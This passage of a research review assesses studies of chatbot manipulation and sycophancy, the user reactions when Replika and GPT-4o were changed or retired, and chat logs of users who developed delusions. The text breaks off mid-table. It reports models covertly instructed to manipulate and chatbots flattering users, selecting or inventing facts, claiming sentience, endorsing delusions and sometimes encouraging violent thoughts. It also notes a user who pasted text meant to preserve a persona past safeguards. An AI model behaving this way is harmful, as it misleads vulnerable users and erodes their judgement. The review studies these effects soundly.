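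If manipulation is defined by the company's interest, however, "I exist solely for you" might not count. The line made people want to quit the app, so it may well lose the company customers, yet it is about as plain an attempt to exploit someone's sympathy as the audit found. A definition based on how the influence works handles this case better. The chatbot won't suffer when the user leaves, so the plea gives her no true reason to stay. "You're leaving already?" is less clearly manipulative, and it was the most common tactic, so a stricter coder could lower the audit's 37% figure considerably.

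Intent still affects how much blame a company deserves, and it can change over time. A developer that trained a model to lengthen conversations may not have foreseen that it would generate messages begging users to stay. But if the developer leaves the model unchanged after learning how often this happens, it has chosen to keep the behavior.

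## Randomised tests of flattery and persuasion

The pleas in the companion-app audit kept people chatting for another minute or so, but nobody checked whether they changed anyone's mind. Other researchers have randomised what a chatbot argues for, or how readily it agrees, and measured beliefs and decisions. Most of their participants were ordinary adults recruited online, so the results are relevant to the common defence that chatbots sway only people who were already vulnerable.

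### Google DeepMind's nine studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people. Each study covered one country (the UK, the US or India) and one subject (public policy, investing or health supplements).

Participants first rated an opinion from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy. A randomly chosen third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to argue for one side. For half of these participants, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards participants rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking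 a small bonus on the investment they had chosen. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having a second language model check every reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and attempts to make users doubt their own perception. They measured efficacy by comparing what people who used the model believed and did with what people who read the cards believed and did. The table covers participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards and gives the share who switched, calculated from the paper's counts.

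| Subject | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did on policy and investing, but on health only the version told to manipulate did. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they were written as reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

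Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40% of those who talked to the model about a policy agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. The difference in donations (15% versus 12%) was not significant. In the investing studies, about 61% staked their bonus after talking to the model and 52% after reading cards.

These differences include everything a conversation adds to a set of cards, such as more facts and answers to a person's own questions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking helped people understand the technical side of the investments. They call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because a good argument can also change someone's mind. The large effect in investing is therefore not an estimate of how well manipulation works.

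### Whether more manipulative cues changed more minds

Comparing the two versions of the model comes closer to isolating the effect of manipulation. In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one cue, against 8.8% from the version given only a goal. Among opponents, 49% switched sides with the manipulative version and 46% with the goal-only version, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 500 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from 3 points in favour of the goal-only version to nearly 10 points in favour of the manipulative one.

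Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues (propensity) does not reliably predict how much it influences people (efficacy). Their full results are still compatible with a small effect of manipulation. They compared the version told to manipulate with the other version on four outcomes in each of three subjects, and it did at least as well in all twelve comparisons. Only three of the differences were significant, one in investing and two in health. It's hard to say whether the cues were responsible, because the researchers counted them only in the policy studies, where none of the four differences was significant.

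The results for particular cues are also hard to interpret, because the researchers did not randomise the cues. People were less likely to come to agree with the model when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The counts of cues are uncertain too, because the model that checked for them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

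The 8.8% figure comes from a model that was covertly trying to win someone over, so it overstates what an ordinary user would see. In conversations with simulated users, a version asked only to help the user decide produced cues in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% for a version with a covert goal.

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, for instance, they were more willing to act, although fewer of them strengthened their existing beliefs. These figures combine people who read cards with people who talked to the model, so they show that populations respond differently to one-sided information, but not that one population is more open to a model's manipulation than another.

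### Flattery about personal conflicts

Gemini often tried to move people away from their own view, whereas a sycophantic chatbot sides with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

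The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising. The table gives the difference in ratings between the sycophantic and critical groups, in points on a seven-point scale.

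| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

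People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Many described it as fair or objective.

The effect of flattery on people's judgement depended little on their traits. It held after the researchers adjusted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, although in one experiment it was stronger among people who viewed AI positively. It was also stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, but they formed that view after reading the reply, and people easily see a reply that agrees with them as objective. Neither a human-like tone nor an AI label changed how much the advice influenced people, although they trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI.

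### What the flattering chatbot is compared with

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, so their results don't show whether flattery made participants surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure. The researchers left out a neutral reply because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, created a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove validating language from its replies. In one study of 1,099 people, a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. The results suggest that criticism accounts for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although their questions were slightly different.

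A three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one brought people's inclination to ask the AI for advice closer to their inclination to ask friends and family, and made them slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation.

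Experiments can also compare chatbots with no chatbot at all. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had about 1,500 Americans make ten decisions each, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision without a chatbot, after a three-minute chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

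The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, compared with deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, so it seems to have supplied useful information along with the flattery. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap neither shrank nor grew.

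An ordinary chatbot's advice can therefore moderate people's decisions, though it would moderate them more if it flattered less. To decide whether to consult a chatbot, a person needs to know how taking its advice compares with deciding alone. A developer choosing how agreeable to make a chatbot needs to know how more and less flattering versions compare. The decisions in this experiment were fairly impersonal, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may have a larger effect when a person's identity is at stake.

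That difference may also explain why the studies found different preferences. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots on a personal problem, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. A person choosing an investment mainly wants information, and the ordinary chatbot may already have been as flattering as most people like.

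### One round of a delusional spiral

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, worked out what could happen if they don't. Prompted by reports of people who became deluded during long conversations with chatbots, they built a mathematical model of a user who is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The simulated chatbot has no aim of convincing her of either. Each round has four steps:

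1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot collects two relevant facts, each of which may point either way.
3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial reply gives one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
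4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and the next round begins.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose a user starts at even odds that vaccines are dangerous and tells a chatbot she is worried. The chatbot replies with a report of a severe reaction. She thinks an impartial source would be twice as likely to give her such a report if vaccines were dangerous as if they were safe, so her odds double. If she keeps voicing the worry and gets a new report of the same strength each time, her odds double with each report.

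| Reports received | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about where the reports come from. If the chatbot would have found or invented an alarming report whether or not vaccines are safe, each report is equally likely either way. The ratio in the formula is then 1, and she should still be at even odds after five reports. The process also reinforces itself, because the more she believes something, the more often she says it and the more often the chatbot backs it up.

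Chandra and colleagues used weaker evidence, with each item multiplying the odds by 1.5. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted a spiral whenever the user became at least 99% confident of the wrong answer, which takes twelve more items for that answer than against it. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. The other half became just as sure of the right answer, but for no better reason, because the user's first stated opinion was equally likely to be right or wrong and the chatbot supported it either way.

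### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Stopping the chatbot from making things up reduces spirals but doesn't eliminate them, because it can still choose which fact to report. With the paper's figures, any one fact has a 40% chance of pointing to the wrong answer, but the chance that at least one of two facts does is 64% (1 − 0.6²). When the user voices the false belief, a sycophantic reply is therefore more likely than not to support it with a true fact. Spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

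Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has been warned how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but has to estimate from its replies how often this one is sycophantic. The warning made spirals much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, spirals declined because constant flattery is easy to detect. Spirals still occurred when the user was warned and the chatbot could only say true things. A truthful chatbot that selected its facts misled the warned user more often than one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to notice.

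The effect on the warned user has to be small, however. If she starts at even odds and understands how the chatbot works, she will mathematically reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation out of 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny rate affects many people when a billion use chatbots. But the result in which half of users spiral depends on a user who is ideally rational only in how she calculates. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and never reconsiders, even after a hundred agreeable replies.

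The model also assumes that the user hears nothing from friends, doctors or newspapers, and that the chatbot never runs out of fresh evidence, whereas a real one may repeat an argument that should count only once. Starting the user at even odds also makes a spiral more likely. If she instead starts at a thousand to one against an idea, the odds in its favour must double ten times to reach even. Until then she will nearly always voice the sensible view, and the chatbot will support it. The model therefore explains how a suspicion the user already takes seriously could grow better than it explains how an outlandish belief begins. It represents disposition as the user's starting odds and her trust in the source.

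Experiments have given conflicting results on whether real people make the naive user's mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) makes a similar mathematical argument and tests it on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three are even. Among people who saw further examples chosen at random, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who got their examples from an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. That was about as low as the rate with a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Participants don't seem to have allowed for how the chatbot picked its examples.

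Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that people make some allowance for flattery. Frequent users of AI moved further from their initial leaning than infrequent users did, which fits the idea that experience teaches people to discount flattery, although the two groups may differ in other ways. People can discount the amount of flattery they are used to without spotting it in a particular reply, and they seem to be poor at spotting it. *Invisible Saboteurs (2025)* reports that half of 24 people who used both a more and a less sycophantic chatbot noticed no difference, and that experience with AI did not predict who noticed one.

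### Whether only vulnerable people are swayed

Some of these effects are so large that, if only vulnerable people are swayed, a large part of the public must be vulnerable. An average effect in an ordinary sample isn't enough to show this, because a few people who changed a great deal could produce it. But nobody can move more than six points on a seven-point scale. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, flattery and criticism produced averages 2.04 points apart, so the choice of reply must have affected at least a third of participants. In the live chats, it must have affected at least a sixth. The same reasoning applies to Gemini's effect on investors. With the model that had only a goal, 62% of opponents switched sides, compared with 35% with the cards, so at least 27 in every 100 responded differently to the two.

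A more modest claim is that vulnerable people are swayed more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues planned tests of this in advance and found no stronger effects among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. But their three-week trial, like the UK trial of relationship-seeking models, was too small to detect realistic differences in how strongly people are affected. With about 340 people in each group, the three-week trial would probably have missed the difference even if flattery had affected isolated people twice as much as others.

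The experiments also measured everyday judgements, such as how sure people felt about a quarrel after one conversation. Changes like that can be common even if delusions, such as believing that the world is a simulation, depend on an illness or some other rare disposition. None of these researchers set out to recruit people at risk of psychosis, and it would be unethical to test whether flattery could make them delusional. The claim that only vulnerable people are affected is therefore wrong about ordinary opinions but could still be right about delusions.

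## What happened when companies changed the model

The trials of flattery and persuasion gave people a chatbot they had no history with. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year may react differently, but researchers could not ethically build up such a bond in order to break it. Companies sometimes break these bonds when they update or withdraw a model. Because the model changes on a known date while its users stay the same, this is a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that resembles a trial. It comes close to a model contrast among people who are already attached.

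Even a perfect natural experiment of this kind would show only how people respond to losing a behaviour. They may have become attached for a different reason, just as someone who moved to a town for work may be heartbroken to leave because of her friends there.

### Replika without erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka, the company behind Replika, then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, everywhere without warning. Chatbots that had previously engaged in it now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the old version.

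In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts by Replika users from January and February 2023.

| Average posts per day | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Negative | 23 | 141 |
| Positive | 24 | 60 |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts mentioning mental health problems went from 4 to 63, and posts mentioning refunds from 3 to 321. The negative share did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the reaction. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, but 60 linked it to changes in Replika, and 40 to losing the companion altogether.

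This is good evidence that the change upset people, but it doesn't show how many. Only 3,784 of roughly 2.5 million active users wrote the posts. The study also compares posts rather than people, so some of the rise may come from unhappy users who had never posted before.

It is also unclear which change upset users. Free users, who never had erotic role-play, said their companions' personalities had changed too, and Luka may have adjusted its filters several times that month. People could have been mourning the sex, the warmth or the sense that their companion wanted them.

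### Imagined updates

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of behaviour more directly by asking 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. They randomly assigned whether the companion stayed the same or turned cold, and whether the company offered a way back to the old version. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn.

| Average mourning | No way back | Option to go back |
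|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

People expected to mourn much more if the chatbot became cold, and the option to undo the change removed only part of the mourning they expected. However, people may not be good at predicting their own grief.

In another imagined update, the companion could now talk to thousands more people and was in love with over 600 of them. Mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change and 21 for a companion that had only become better at language. The scenario didn't describe the companion as treating the user any worse. It mainly changed what the user knew about the companion, so learning something new can harm a bond even if the treatment stays the same. The user's expectation of being the only one isn't clearly projection, since Replika let subscribers choose "partner" or "spouse" as the relationship.

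Grief after a change in behaviour therefore suggests that the bond depended on that behaviour, but grief alone proves neither manipulation nor projection. Ben, the hypothetical user with the patient Spanish tutor, would probably be sad if an update made the tutor curt, even though it had never manipulated him. A user who had imagined her chatbot's devotion might grieve just from reading that the company had replaced the model.

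### The flattering update and the end of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, long the standard model in ChatGPT, went through several such changes. In April 2025 an update made it excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that changes to the model's default personality could be unsettling or distressing. In principle, a change followed by a reversal is a strong test, because few coincidences would make attachment rise and then fall on the right dates. But a bond can hardly form in a few days, so this episode provides little evidence about whether flattery creates one.

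The next change went the other way. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users on 6 and 7 August 2025, according to Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that by that Sunday, chief executive Sam Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. Paying subscribers soon had it again. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

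OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many people had been attached to the model, because it was no longer the default and free users had lost it months earlier. Some supporters were still trying to bring it back in October 2026, when the Chinese outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) described a proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run it independently.

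De Freitas and his colleagues have since compared the GPT-5 launch with the Replika change, using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each. Boles reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT ones. People on both said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts about this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, as did about 15% of the ChatGPT posts.

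The rise may have been larger for Replika because the app focuses on intimacy. But it could also be because Luka gave no warning, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, or because the two forums attract different people. The size of the rise also depends on the method. Using daily averages, the earlier study put Replika's starting share at about 25%, nearly double the 13% in the later one.

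Some ChatGPT users were annoyed rather than grieving. Platformer describes complaints about getting less capable models. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts the reasons #Keep4o supporters gave into categories that include response quality and users' rights as well as trust and relationships. De Freitas told Boles that he doesn't know how much of the reaction comes from differences between users, such as having fewer offline friends, but he suspects that both those differences and the apps' design contribute.

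### Whether the new models were colder

Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models. The scripts covered 14 emotional situations, including grief, self-harm and a romantic approach to the chatbot. A language model scored each of the 2,100 replies.

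GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on taking care with advice best left to professionals (9.28 against 9.70). Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this shift for a loss of empathy.

If they are right, part of the coldness came from how users read the replies. That would fit the experiments in which a label or description changed how people felt about a chatbot, since users knew that OpenAI had replaced the model. But the evidence is weak. Scores close to the maximum leave little room for one model to beat another. The model tested, GPT-5-mini, is also smaller than GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. The scripted users had no history with the chatbot, and a clinical scale for empathy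 may not measure the jokes, pet names and rhythm by which someone recognises a companion.

### Moving a companion to another model

Some users respond to a change by rebuilding the companion. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who write instructions to keep a companion's behaviour steady through updates, or who move it to another company's platform, typically using a description of the character and records of old conversations.

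If a user gives her old conversations to a second model and the bond survives, the bond can't have depended on one particular model. Much of it seems to carry over with the user, through the companion's name, the shared history and her own expectations. But this doesn't show that she was projecting all along. The old conversations contain thousands of the first model's replies, and the second model can imitate their manner, so the first model's behaviour may have carried over too.

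For other users, the move fails or they don't try it. One person in Lai's study, quoted by The Decoder, said of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Fortune (2026) reports that some people tried to set up their own GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where the model was still available. This suggests that something about that model mattered to them, or at least that they believed it did.

On 15 July 2026, as new rules on humanlike AI took effect in China, at least two large platforms removed the companions that users had created. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten people who had lost AI lovers. Some users loaded chat records of over a million characters into programs on their own computers. Others said goodbye because they thought a companion would not be the same after a move. One graduate student wanted to move hers but couldn't take the chat history, because another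 user had created the character. A failed move may therefore reflect a platform's rules rather than the user's bond with the companion. Nobody has counted how many moves succeed.

### Whom users blame

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read about 800 posts from five Reddit forums to learn how people explain the loss of a companion. Many saw the companion as separate from the software that ran it. They blamed the company, believed the companion was intact but trapped, in one case "behind the Safety Layer", and kept trying to rescue it. Others thought the companion itself had changed and tended to look back on the relationship as over. A small minority considered the companion and the model the same thing, so to them a new model was a new being. People who had ended the relationship themselves took responsibility for the ending and seemed to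 find closure more easily.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that these interpretations shape how people respond more than the technical change does. People who faced similar updates clearly interpreted them differently, which is evidence that users contribute something. But posts collected at one point in time can't show whether the interpretation or the response came first. Someone in great distress may cling to the idea that her companion is still in there because believing it is gone would be worse. People who choose to leave may also have been less attached, or more ready to go, than people whose companion disappeared.

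Users who believe their companion is trapped behind the filter seem to be projecting, since no hidden person is there. But the chatbot may have encouraged the belief. One user wrote that her companion wanted a better memory "for her own sake". If the chatbot had told her so, she was taking its words at face value. Because the posts give only the user's side, readers can tell whom users blame but not whether the blame is fair.

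### Thirty disruptions

Do and colleagues listed 30 occasions from 2023 to 2026 on which a company changed, restricted or closed an AI companion. For 19 of these, they analysed Reddit posts from 90 days before the event to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to control for wider changes in mood.

After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by about 11%, although the second estimate is also compatible with no change. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 2.2% would afterwards. Disruptions that removed something the relationship relied on, such as a model or a feature, raised the odds of suicidal language about 46% more than other disruptions did.

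This suggests that losing access hurts users more than a change in the companion's manner. But the comparison rests on few events, since only four of the 30 changed the underlying model and left the companion in place. The list omits updates that nobody minded, because events that didn't cut off access entirely were included only if they had provoked a documented negative reaction. Software that detects distress from the wording of posts may also misclassify talk of a companion's "death".

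The control forums help account for events that affect everyone, but not for press coverage of the change itself. Articles about upset users bring more upset users to post on the chatbot's forum, but not on a forum about films.

### A staggered rollout

A company could avoid most of these problems by switching users to a new model in random order, say a fifth of them each week. In the first week, the four fifths still on the old model are a control group exposed to the same news and events. The company can measure loneliness and attachment before anyone switches, and can ask a random sample of all users, including the great majority who never post, how they feel.

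Suppose 0.5% of users are seriously distressed in an ordinary week, and after the first switch the figure is 3% among switched users and 1% among those still waiting. A before-and-after comparison of the switched users would put the effect at 2.5 percentage points. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups would show that the switch itself accounts for 2 points. The other half point comes from the news or from fear of being next. With about 770 people in each group, a survey would have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point difference.

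A company could also separate the effect of the model from the effect of what users believe about it. With users' advance consent, it could keep each companion's name, memory and instructions, run it on either the old or the new model, and ask users which one they think they have. If users miss the old model only when they believe it is gone, their belief mostly explains the reaction. If users who unknowingly have the new model feel that their companion has become a stranger, the replies mostly explain it.

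Neither test would show how the bonds began. To find out, a company would have to randomly assign new users to the old or the new model and measure who becomes attached over several months, before it changes or withdraws either model.

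## Chat logs of people who developed delusions

A trial that tried to make people delusional would be unethical, so researchers have to start with people who have already had delusions and work backwards. The most useful evidence is a full record of what the user and the chatbot wrote. The case of the software developer who believed her husband was writing her chatbot's replies lacks such a record.

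### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed chat logs from 19 people. Some had answered a survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide.

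The logs differ in whether the chatbot or the user seems to have led. One participant came to believe they could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. Another showed the chatbot articles that cast doubt on its claims about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. But a third asked the chatbot to disregard reality, and a fourth asked it for a text that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted that text into one conversation after another.

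To measure such things across all the logs, Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain. They drew an initial 53 from the logs and psychiatric checklists, then revised them over several rounds. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each code fitted every message, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest, including those about violence and self-harm.

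Seven of the researchers checked the results on 560 messages, 20 for each code, and three people rated each message. The model had matched half of the messages to the code, and the other half were random. The table shows, for some of the codes, the share of user or chatbot messages that matched and how many of the checked matches a majority of raters confirmed.

| Code | Share of messages | Matches confirmed |
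|---|---|---|
| User: delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| User: romantic interest in the chatbot | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot: praise or encouragement | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot: grand significance of the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot: delusional thinking | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot: claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot: romantic interest in the user | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

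The shares are averages in which each participant counts equally. This matters because three people account for 57% of all the messages.

The raters agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.61, and the model agreed with their majority view at 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Across all 28 codes, the model missed only 8 of the 191 matches the raters found, but it also reported 116 that they rejected, so most of the shares are probably too high. The share for claims of sentience looks fairly reliable and the share for grand significance could be far too high, but the check covered only 20 messages per code.

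Chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did, but they didn't necessarily contribute twice as much, because their replies are usually longer than users' messages and give a coder more text in which to find a match.

The most alarming result needs similar caution. Moore and colleagues report that in 82 messages where users expressed violent thoughts about other people, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in only a sixth. Two researchers read all of these user messages, but the model labeled the chatbot's replies. In the check, the raters agreed with the model on only 3 of 10 replies it had marked as encouraging violence. Even a much lower rate would be serious, but this estimate is too uncertain for comparing chatbot models.

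### Romance and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high, and the odds that it would claim or imply that it was sentient were 3.9 times as high. These ratios are larger than the corresponding ratios of probabilities. Romantic messages from the chatbot made up about 11.5% of all messages, so the chance of at least one in any three messages would be about 31%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that chance to 77%, which is two and a half times as high.

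The baseline is also an average moment across all the logs, including long discussions of physics and career plans. A chatbot in the middle of a love scene will probably write something romantic whatever the user has just typed. Some of the 7.4 therefore reflects the kind of conversation, and only a comparison of messages within the same scene would show how much the user's own words contributed.

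On average, the rest of the conversation was also more than twice as long after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied sentience.

Romance might prolong conversations, since a declaration of love gives someone a reason to stay. But absorption in the chatbot might equally explain both, since a person who is already absorbed is more likely to declare love and to keep talking. Many participants feared that their particular chatbot would be erased, and someone with that fear may keep a single conversation going for weeks.

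The calculation can't show whether the romance came first. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through. At any such position, the number of messages remaining is a fixed share of the total, so halfway through a 400-message conversation, 200 remain. The result therefore shows little more than that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, and it could look much the same if people became romantic only after talking for hours.

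The calculation also doesn't adjust for differences between users, so a few romantic people who kept long conversations could produce the whole pattern. A better test would compare conversations by the same person that had all reached, say, their fiftieth message, to see whether those with romance by that point went on longer. Even then, a lonely evening could lead to both romance and a longer conversation. Moore and colleagues say in their abstract that such messages could promote long use or result from it, but in their conclusion they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which is more than the analysis can support.

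### Four pathways and an equation

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to ask whether users drive the delusion alone while the chatbot merely echoes them. They reduced each message to a yes or no for whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how earlier delusional messages change the chance of later ones along four pathways:

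- **User to chatbot:** the chatbot mirrors a delusion that the user has expressed.
- **Chatbot to user:** the chatbot's message reinforces the user's belief.
- **User to user:** the user's belief becomes entrenched as they repeat it.
- **Chatbot to chatbot:** the chatbot stays consistent with its own earlier replies, which are part of the text from which it produces the next one.

The equation for the user's messages is:

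log-odds that the next message is delusional = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the participant's usual level, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's own. The β terms are the strengths of the two pathways. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding to them multiplies the odds. A matching equation, with its own α, β and z, predicts the chatbot's messages.

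Each z grows with new delusional messages and fades with every turn:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

The decay rate λ (lambda) sets how fast the influence fades, with a half-life of 0.69 ÷ λ turns. A turn is one message from the side being influenced. For the chatbot's influence on the user, λ is 0.86, so 42% of the influence remains after each turn. After a single delusional reply, z is 0.42 at the user's next message and 0.18 at the one after. If every reply is delusional, the influence accumulates, and z rises from 0.42 to 0.60 to 0.68 before levelling off at 0.73. Every z returns to zero when a new conversation starts.

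The next table gives the estimates. Its last three columns are calculated from them and show how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of a delusional message one, two and three turns later.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | After 1 turn | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
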